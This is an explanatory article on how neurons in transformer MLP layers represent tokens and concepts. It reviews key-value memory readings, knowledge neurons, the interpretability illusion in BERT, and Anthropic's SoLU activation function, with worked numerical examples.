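# How neurons in transformer MLP layers represent tokens and concepts

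## What an MLP neuron does, and what it means for one to stand for a token or a concept

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers or FFNs, process each position separately. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, each of which produces a single number, its activation, at each position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand, have put a lot of effort into finding out what those numbers represent.

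Some neurons respond to one particular fragment of a word, while others respond to a kind of text, whatever words it contains. Many respond to a mixture that nobody has managed to describe. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called the resulting inability to understand MLP layers a major obstacle to further progress in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They introduced SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, and several of the clearest examples of interpretable neurons come from the models they trained with it.

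### Tokens and the residual stream

Language models operate on tokens rather than words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, and rarer ones are split into several. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, "stragglers" is split into "st", "rag" and "glers". None of these tokens has anything to do with falling behind, and "rag" is also a word with an unrelated meaning. To handle "stragglers" sensibly, a model therefore has to work out its meaning from the three tokens together, and to write the word it has to predict them in order, one at a time.

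The model keeps a vector for each position in the text. This vector starts as a learned vector for the token at that position (the token's embedding), and each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lays out how the stream determines the model's predictions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix W_U, the unembedding, to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and so is each logit. We can therefore ask how much a single neuron added to the score of a single token.

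### The MLP layer as a formula

Write x for the residual stream at one position as the MLP layer receives it, after a normalization step that rescales it. The layer computes a longer vector h of neuron activations and then maps it back to the size of the stream:

h = g(W_in x)

MLP(x) = W_out h

W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, and g is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. Neuron i takes the dot product of its input weight vector and the stream. The dot product is large when the stream points in a similar direction to the input weights. The neuron applies g to the result to get its activation, h_i, then adds its output weight vector, multiplied by h_i, to the stream. When researchers say that a neuron "reads" a direction, "fires" and "writes" another direction, they mean only these steps. The layer's output is the sum of what its neurons write.

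The hidden vector is typically about four times as long as the stream (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer.

Without g, the two matrices could be replaced by a single one, and the layer could only perform a linear map. The simplest choice of g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GeLU, the usual choice in models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation, is a smoothed version, close to z · sigmoid(1.7z). It turns 2 into about 1.94 and −5 into almost exactly zero, but it gives small negative outputs for small negative inputs (−0.5 becomes about −0.15).

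Most current open models use a gated form instead. Each neuron now has two vectors of input weights, so it takes two readings of the stream, and its activation is a product:

h_i = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish(z) is z · sigmoid(z), so it has nearly the same shape as GeLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) lists Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen among the models with this design, called SwiGLU. Google's Gemma has the same design but uses GeLU instead of Swish.

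The second factor can be negative, which lets a neuron subtract a large multiple of its output weights from the stream. If the gate reading is 2 and the other reading is −3, for example, the activation is about −5.3. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that raises the score of the token "when" if its activation is strongly negative and lowers it if the activation is positive. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. That convention suits ReLU, but it would miss this neuron's negative activations, which are the easiest part of its behavior to understand. Papers also differ in which number they record. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes the gate factor alone as the activation, which doesn't show whether the neuron added or subtracted its output weights.

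Having two reading vectors also lets a neuron be more selective about its input. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular but both fairly close to the direction (1, 1). The neuron fires strongly and positively only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. With just one of the vectors, it would respond to half the plane. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and found it in many of the neurons they examined by hand.

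### Why neurons are special directions

A layer's activations form a vector, which one can describe in any coordinate system. It isn't obvious why the neuron coordinates should be more likely to have meanings of their own than the coordinates of a rotated system.

We have no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so if we rotate the stream and apply the opposite rotation in every matrix that touches it, every coordinate changes but the model's outputs stay the same (leaving aside details of the normalization). Elhage and colleagues describe this as the stream having no privileged basis.

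The MLP's hidden vector is different because the nonlinearity g acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the hidden layer therefore changes what the model computes. The neurons are called a privileged basis because they are the one set of axes along which the nonlinearity acts.

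Training might line meanings up with neurons because a network can suppress or pass a quantity most cleanly when that quantity has a neuron to itself. This argument doesn't show whether training does so, or how often, which are empirical questions.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers often find neurons that respond to several things with no apparent connection. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while those that respond to one describable thing are called monosemantic. The observation is older than transformers. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces it through work on vision models, including a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of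 neurons.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. It holds that a network can use more features than it has neurons, so it represents them along overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as requiring both that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoding procedure still recovers each feature's value to within a stated error.

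Their smallest example fits two features into one number. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the network stores the first minus the second. If the number is 1, the first feature is on; if it is −1, the second is. The scheme fails when both are on, because the number is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently one time in a hundred, both are on in one of every ten thousand inputs. Sharing a number therefore causes few errors when features are rare, and most of what a text could be about is absent from any given sentence.

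Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features that lie along two neurons, then rotate the features by 45 degrees. Both neurons are now polysemantic because each responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere with each other. A neuron that seems polysemantic may also have a single meaning that nobody has thought of yet. Elhage and colleagues cannot rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, though they think this explanation is less likely.

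The literature often conflates polysemanticity with superposition. Feldhus and Kopf, for instance, present the first as a consequence of the second. The difference matters in practice because superposition implies that studying neurons one by one is the wrong method. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders for this reason. These are second networks that re-express a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of learned features. If a neuron instead has a single meaning that no one has recognized, it needs a better description.

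### Token or concept, on the way in and on the way out

A token neuron can be described by naming particular tokens or short token sequences. A concept neuron has to be described by a meaning or kind of text, which many different tokens could express. For example, a neuron that fires on the word *apple* is a token neuron, while one that fires on any phrase about music is a concept neuron.

But a neuron has input weights and output weights, and the question arises separately for each. Gerstner and Schütze build their whole classification on comparing the two sides. All four combinations occur:

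| | Writes toward a token | Writes toward a concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Fires on a token** | On "st", raises "rag" | On "ing" after "Trend", contributes the word "Trending" |
| **Fires on a concept** | On talk of present-day habits, raises "these" | On base64 text, raises base64-like strings in general |

The "st" neuron is in the last layer of one of the SoLU models. Elhage and colleagues think the model already represents the word "stragglers" but has to output it one token at a time, and that this neuron helps it do so.

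The "Trending" neuron is in an early layer and seems to do the reverse, marking two fragments as one word. The evidence for what it outputs is weaker. Elhage and colleagues observed when the neuron fires, and inferred from this and its early position that it gives later layers a representation of the word.

The "these" neuron belongs to OLMo-7B. Both of its input vectors detect when the residual stream contains predictions such as "today" or "nowadays" but not "these". One passage that activates it is about social media tools that come and go at the drop of a hat, where "these days" would be a natural continuation. The neuron affects a single token, although no single token in the passage accounts for its activation. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron and their other case studies because they expected them to be interpretable, so the example shows that such neurons exist but is little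 evidence of how common they are.

Base64 encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits, and is common in web addresses. The base64 neuron, from a one-layer SoLU model, makes many mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely. The shortest accurate description of this output is "more base64", though one could also call it token-level and list all the fragments.

That last case shows that the difference between a token and a concept is a matter of degree. Feldhus and Kopf place concepts on a range from words starting with "anti-" to names of capital cities, and concepts at the "anti-" end are hardly distinguishable from a list of tokens.

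A controlled comparison can help distinguish neurons that respond to a token from those that respond to a concept. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, uses Python code, where the word "for" can open a loop or appear in a comment, in a string, or as part of a name. He takes each neuron's average activation on "for" as a loop keyword, subtracts its average on the same token in other roles, and divides the difference by how much that neuron's activation varies on ordinary code. A score of 2 means the neuron's average activation is higher by twice its usual variation when "for" is a loop keyword. A neuron that only detects the token "for" should score near zero. A high score doesn't show whether the neuron would also respond to a loop that starts with "while", as a neuron for the concept of a loop should.

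### Two instruments

The usual evidence about a neuron's input side is a set of top-activating examples. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and keeps the snippets where it was highest. Gerstner and Schütze searched 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data in this way. Elhage and colleagues typically looked at 20 snippets of a few paragraphs each and tried to find one rule that covered at least 80 percent of the strongest firings. Increasingly, researchers use another language model to read the snippets and describe the neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a prompt that limits the description to 50 words and rules out vague ones. It also handles positive and negative activations separately, which is necessary for gated neurons.

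The method is quick but biased, because 20 snippets out of millions show only a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron might fire most strongly on German legal text and at half strength on a dozen other things. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would tend to have one meaning overall, but they later added a warning to their paper that further experiments had made them less optimistic. The snippets also leave out counterexamples, so even if all 20 concern music, the neuron may not fire on most writing about music.

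The basic tool for studying a neuron's output is the direct logit effect, the product of the neuron's output weights and the unembedding matrix W_U. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the neuron's output weights are (0.5, 0.5). The neuron's direct effect on a token is the dot product of these weights with the token's column of W_U. For "rag", whose column is (2, 1), the effect is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Now let the stream be (0.5, −0.5) and the neuron's input weights be (3, −1). Their dot product is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neuron therefore adds 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1) to the stream, which becomes (1.5, 0.5).

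| Token | Column of W_U | Direct effect per unit of activation | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rag | (2, 1) | +1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| ing | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| the | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The activation was 2, so every logit has moved by twice the direct effect. After the softmax, the probability of "rag" has risen from 45 to 97 percent. In a gated model the activation could have been −2, and the same weights would have pushed "rag" below 2 percent. Calculating the direct effect requires only the weights, not any text, and on a real model it gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A researcher then reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. If a handful of them score far above or below the rest of the vocabulary, the neuron writes toward tokens.

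How much a neuron's direct logit effect reveals depends on the neuron's layer. In a one-layer model, only the unembedding follows the MLP, so apart from the final normalization, the direct effect is the neuron's entire effect. Elhage and colleagues could therefore use it to check their interpretation of the base64 neuron. In a deep model, later layers read what an early neuron writes and may transform it completely. The direct logit effect of the "Trending" neuron could look like noise even if the neuron works perfectly.

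Neither method shows whether the model's predictions depend on the neuron. Testing that requires switching the neuron off and seeing what changes. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Switching off all six disrupted most predictions after "an", but switching off any one of them did almost no damage.

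## Reading feed-forward layers as memories, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, most research on the insides of transformers focused on attention, although MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that an MLP layer works as a memory in which each neuron is one entry. In their account, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and its output weights are a value that favors the tokens likely to follow that pattern. For example, a neuron that fires on "one ship of the" would make "line" a more likely next token.

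### Keys and values

The terms come from an earlier type of network called a neural memory, which stores pairs of vectors. Given an input x, it takes the dot product of x with every key k_i, applies a softmax to turn the products into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values v_i:

memory(x) = Σ_i softmax_i(x · k) v_i

If we call the input weights of neuron i its key and the output weights its value, the formula for an ungated MLP layer becomes

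MLP(x) = Σ_i g(x · k_i) v_i

The only difference is that g doesn't force the weights to add up to one, so an MLP layer can retrieve hundreds of entries at full strength, or almost none. (Attention layers have keys and values of their own, which are unrelated to these.)

The inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the resemblance in 2017, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same formula. But the formula holds for any layer of this form, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence of what a trained model stores. Geva and colleagues had to examine actual keys and values to find that out.

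### What the keys match

In "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2020), Geva et al. studied a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They sampled 160 neurons, 10 from the 4,096 in each layer. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data (the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation. A graduate student in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, labeling each pattern shallow if it was something such as a recurring phrase, and semantic if it was a recurring topic.

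The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fired on prefixes that ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron there fired on passages about television shows, and another fired on prefixes that ended partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

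These labels involve a lot of judgment. Geva and colleagues print one fully annotated example, a neuron in layer 5, for which 21 of the 25 prefixes end in "press". Those prefixes mention players pressing buttons, post-match press conferences and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press, so the neuron seems to respond to the token regardless of its meaning. The annotator also recorded a semantic pattern, "Press/news related", for four of the prefixes, but three of those four also end in "press". A pattern that covers three texts out of 25 is easy to find, and Geva and colleagues did not give annotators the top prefixes for random directions as a comparison.

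A test without annotators supports the trend across layers. Geva and colleagues removed the first, the last or a random token from the top 50 prefixes of each of 1,600 randomly chosen neurons. Removing the last token affected the activation more than removing the first, but the effect of removing the last token was smaller in the upper layers. Neurons there therefore depend less on the current token, though they could still depend on other specific words nearby rather than on meaning.

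The model's vocabulary consists of about 270,000 whole words, so the model rarely has to assemble words from fragments or break them back into fragments for output. This may partly explain why surface patterns became less common in its upper layers, whereas Elhage and colleagues later found token neurons in both the early and late layers of their SoLU models.

### What the values predict

To read a value, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, which gives the direct logit effect described in the previous section. They compared the top-scoring token with the token that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 onward the match rate rose, reaching 3.5 percent.

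A uniformly random guess would match 0.0004 percent of the time, but this is a weak baseline, since "the" alone makes up about one in twenty words of English text. The values that favor one token most strongly are more informative. Of the 100 most extreme, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 favored a token that followed at least one of their neuron's top 50 prefixes. Some matched very well. For example, one neuron fired on phrases like "owing in large" and favored "part", which came next after 92 percent of its top 50 prefixes. There is therefore good support for the full account, in which a neuron's key and value belong together, for a minority of neurons, mostly in the upper layers.

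The low agreement in the lower layers is hard to interpret, because an early neuron's direct effect on the logits may not reflect what the neuron does. Geva and colleagues call it naive to assume that every layer represents tokens in the same way as the final layer.

The layer also combines many entries at once, though the word "memory" suggests that it looks up one at a time. Geva and colleagues found that between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical prefix. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top token for the layer's summed output differed from the top token of every neuron in the layer. They conjectured that these sums often lower the score of the model's current best guess so that another candidate can replace it.

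### From promoted tokens to concepts

The follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), contradicted the veto conjecture. It measured how much each of the ten neurons that contributed most in each layer raised or lowered the leading candidate tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model, a token that rose to first place and stayed there got an average boost of 8.5 from the neuron that raised it most, while the contributions to a token that lost first place roughly canceled out, with a mean of 0.1. Tokens mostly lost first place because others overtook them, except in the last few layers, where a small group of neurons pushed the leading candidate down hard.

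The paper also revised the account of what values contain. In 2020, Geva and colleagues had tested whether a value's top token was the right next token. Now they checked whether its top 30 tokens had something in common. They sampled 10 values per layer from the WikiText model and from a 12-layer GPT-2, whose vocabulary of 50,257 tokens includes word fragments. Graduate students marked every pattern that covered at least four of the 30 tokens and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs), with a separate class for names in the WikiText model. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens.

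The table shows the share of top tokens that the annotators assigned to a concept. The figures for whole-layer outputs exclude concepts consisting of punctuation or very common function words. Including those concepts would raise these figures to 39.4 and 46 percent.

| Vector | WikiText model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a single neuron | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Summed output of a whole layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

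Annotators found concepts in the values of every layer, with an average of 1.5 per value in the WikiText model and 1.1 in GPT-2. This went further than the 2020 result, in which values matched the text only near the top of the model. The comparison with whole-layer outputs also suggests that a layer's output is better read one neuron at a time than as a sum.

I think the step from a list of tokens to a concept is the weak part of the argument.

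The annotator names the concept. Words with related meanings usually have similar columns in the unembedding matrix, so a vector that raises "coffee" will tend to raise "tea" too, whether or not the model treats drinks as a unit. This may be why even random vectors scored 16 to 23 percent. Four variants of the same word are also enough to count as a pattern. The top ten tokens of one GPT-2 value, for example, are almost all forms of "thank", including "THANK" and "thanks". By the definitions used here, that neuron is closer to a token neuron than a concept neuron.

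Annotators also had to judge the tokens without any context, and spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each value. Geva and colleagues argue that this made them miss concepts, and their printed example supports this. In a list with "front", "rear" and "aft", the annotator left "hind" unlabeled, next to a dictionary note that defined it as a kind of fish. But the same annotator also overcounted, recording a "naming" pattern that covered only "Name", "name" and "surname", one token short of the required four.

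Even a correct label describes only part of what the neuron does. It doesn't show when the neuron fires, and in GPT-2 some of the largest contributions came from neurons with negative activations, which promote the tokens at the bottom of the list instead of the top. Later classifications of neurons by their output start from the same product of weights and have the same limitation.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the lists predict a neuron's effect. They picked ten GPT-2 values with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the activations of the corresponding neurons at 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. So the lists are informative about what the neurons do. The result doesn't show that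 the neurons promote a concept of politeness, because making a few polite words more likely could have the same effect.

### Knowledge neurons

If neurons are entries in a memory, some of them might store facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for such neurons in BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They tested it on 27,738 facts, each written as several different sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

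Their attribution method scores each neuron by its contribution to the correct answer. Let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to a, and let ā be its actual activation. The score adds up the gradient of P as the activation goes from zero to ā:

score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

Since only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. For each prompt they selected the neurons that scored at least 20 percent of the maximum, then kept only those that recurred across most phrasings of the same fact. They adjusted the required share of phrasings until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained.

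"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. Suppressing neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect.

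The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, since the method selects neurons because switching them off lowers that probability. A better test used sentences from the web. With the answer masked, the neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that contained both halves of a fact, against 0.019 on sentences that contained only the first half. But wording could explain some of this difference. The two sentences that most activated the Dublin neurons both contain the phrase "the capital and largest city of Ireland".

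Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output weights, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected that the same method also finds neurons for patterns that aren't facts. They applied it to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, it identified one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones, in the same upper layers as the supposed fact neurons. Suppressing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with plural words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both".

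It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, rather than a rule of grammar. The edits flipped at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between the correct and incorrect form. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

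They found similar problems with ROME, a related method that edits a whole MLP weight matrix. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model wrote that people with a toothache go to a lawyer, but it still wrote that people with tooth pain go to the dentist.

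The objection is strong against the claim that a few neurons hold a fact, because someone who knows a fact can reword it and use it in either direction. It is weaker against concept neurons, since a neuron that affects "these", "several" and "both" alike tracks something more general than any one token, even if its boundaries follow usage rather than grammar. The low rate of flipped decisions may also partly reflect redundancy, as with the six neurons for "an" in Llama-3.1-8B. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to models that also process images.

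### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) criticized the other main method, reading a neuron's top-activating examples, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at what they called neuron 221 of BERT's final layer. In a dataset of Quora questions, its top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each list on its own would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

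The researchers then showed pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences from four datasets, without telling them which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-activating sets for neurons and 14 percent of the random sets, but they also found one in 82 percent of the top-activating sets for random directions. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

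Their explanation is mostly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbors and to resemble one another. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so a different dataset gives a different group of neighbors. Unusual sentences also rank highly for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

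This means we cannot infer what a neuron represents from a coherent list of its top examples on one dataset. Coherent lists are also not evidence that neurons are special directions, unless random directions produce less coherent ones.

Some directions may still have a stable meaning. In the experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the frequency of a common token rose or fell steadily along a neuron's axis in all four datasets for about 2 percent of neuron-token pairs, far more than chance would produce. But the experiment provides little evidence about MLP neurons, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer outputs, not hidden units of an MLP layer. They correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

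The 2020 study of keys used a single dataset, which is a fairly minor problem because the model had been trained only on Wikipedia and the search covered all of its training data. The missing comparison with random directions is more serious. Every sampled neuron had a recognizable pattern, but without that comparison, this result doesn't show whether neurons are better units of meaning than other directions in the layer.

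## The SoLU activation function, 2022

The studies of 2020 and 2021 looked for ways to interpret neurons in existing trained models. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with one intended to make neurons easier to interpret. They trained models of up to 50 billion parameters with the new function and compared these models' neurons with those of ordinary models in a blinded test.

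### Why they changed the architecture

The group had already reverse-engineered small transformers that had attention layers but no MLP layers. They could rewrite these networks in an equivalent form that didn't refer to intermediate activations, so they never had to find out what those activations represented. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this rewriting. Elhage and colleagues compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. To understand a line of code, one has to know what its variables stand for, and the group had made very little progress on working this out in ordinary models, particularly in the first MLP layer.

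In "Softmax Linear Units" (2022), Elhage et al. suspected that superposition was the reason many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated features. If so, they could either train models with less superposition or separate the overlapping features in an ordinary model after training. They chose to train new models because they guessed that avoiding superposition would be easier than undoing it.

The new models also had to perform about as well as the old ones. Interpretability is trivial to gain if performance doesn't matter. A linear regression, for example, is easy to interpret but would be a terrible language model. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and the group doubted that companies would pay millions more for a model that performed the same, even if it was much easier to study.

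SoLU has three properties that should discourage a model from spreading a feature over many neurons. The first is competition, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. Neurons that are active together suppress each other, so neurons that share a feature weaken each other's response to it. The second is approximate sparsity, meaning that only a few neurons in a layer have large activations at once. The third is superlinearity, meaning that doubling a neuron's input more than doubles its output, as squaring does. For example, the input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but squaring each entry gives vectors of length 16 and 8. A feature therefore has a larger effect if it is concentrated on one neuron.

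### From GeLU to SoLU

GeLU, the activation function of the ordinary models, is close to z · sigmoid(1.7z), where z is the neuron's input. The sigmoid function is

sigmoid(z) = e^z / (e^z + 1)

Since 1 is e^0, this is also the weight that a softmax over the two numbers z and 0 would give to z. So a GeLU neuron's input competes only with a fixed zero, and the rest of the layer has no influence on the result. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the inputs of all the neurons in the layer and dropped the factor of 1.7. For neuron i, this gives

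SoLU(z)_i = z_i · e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

or SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z) for the whole layer. SoLU stands for softmax linear unit.

In a layer with four neurons, a feature represented by the first neuron alone might produce the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0). The exponentials are 54.60, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 57.60. The first neuron's softmax weight is 54.60 / 57.60 = 0.948, so its activation is 4 × 0.948 = 3.79. The other activations are zero because their inputs are zero, so SoLU leaves the vector almost unchanged.

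If the inputs are instead (1, −1, 1, −1), as if a feature involved all four neurons, the exponentials are 2.72 and 0.37, twice each, and add up to 6.17. The softmax weights are 0.44 and 0.06, so the activations are (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). GeLU would have given (0.85, −0.15, 0.85, −0.15). The input vector in the first example was twice as long as this one, but its SoLU output is six times as long.

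In a real layer, the softmax is computed over thousands of neurons. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which builds a graph of the token sequences that activate each neuron, uses an openly available SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one of these neurons received an input of 4 and all the others received 0, its softmax weight would be under 0.02 and its activation about 0.07. It would need an input of about 8 to keep half of its value. Training can reduce this effect by pushing the other neurons' inputs well below zero, but a SoLU layer still cannot have many strong activations at once, because its activations add up to a weighted average of its inputs, which is never larger than the largest input.

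### LayerNorm and the loss of performance

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues found that they could repair this by adding a LayerNorm, a standard normalization step, directly after SoLU:

f(z) = LayerNorm(SoLU(z))

LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean from every entry and divides the results by the standard deviation. (This example omits the learned scale and shift factors that usually follow.) For the spread-out vector, the mean is 0.19 and every entry is 0.25 above or below it, so the standard deviation is also 0.25 and the entries become 1 and −1.

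| | On one neuron | Spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
| Length after SoLU | 3.79 | 0.63 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2 | 2 |

Both vectors now have the same length. SoLU had suppressed the spread-out vector, and LayerNorm brought it back to full strength.

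The group added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They came to believe it improved performance at least partly by letting superposition "be smuggled through in smaller activations".

The combination of SoLU and LayerNorm still favors features that have their own neurons. Adding the two input vectors, as if both features were present, gives (5, −1, 1, −1). SoLU turns this into about (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00), and LayerNorm then gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58), almost exactly the output for the first feature alone. So the spread-out feature has a large effect when it is the only feature present, but practically none when a feature with its own neuron is strongly active.

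There is a further complication. The softmax divides every activation in the layer by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any positive factor that all entries share. Therefore

LayerNorm(SoLU(z)) = LayerNorm(z · e^z)

A model trained with z · e^z in place of SoLU would compute the same function. The activation would still be superlinear (raising an input from 2 to 4 multiplies z · e^z by about 15), and neurons would still compete to some extent, because a large activation raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides the others. The softmax denominator changes only the values before LayerNorm. The group interpreted those values, but the layer's output weights multiply the values after LayerNorm.

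With LayerNorm, SoLU no longer reduced performance. The group trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and one without, ranging from 1 to 64 layers and from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. They compared each pair by loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct next token, and converted the difference into an effective size. For example, a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters has an effective size of 2 billion if an ordinary model needs 2 billion parameters to reach the same loss. Every SoLU model had an effective size between 0.95 and 1.05 times its actual size, and the ratio for the largest was 1.01.

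The researchers also tested the models on seven standard sets of questions. SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with no consistent trend overall. Training was less than 1 percent slower. The researchers had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so if anything the comparison is biased against it.

The largest models were too big to keep a whole MLP layer on one processor, so the softmax and LayerNorm ran separately on each processor's share of the neurons. As a result, each neuron competed only with part of its layer. The group saw no substantial effect on performance or interpretability, but they only tested this informally.

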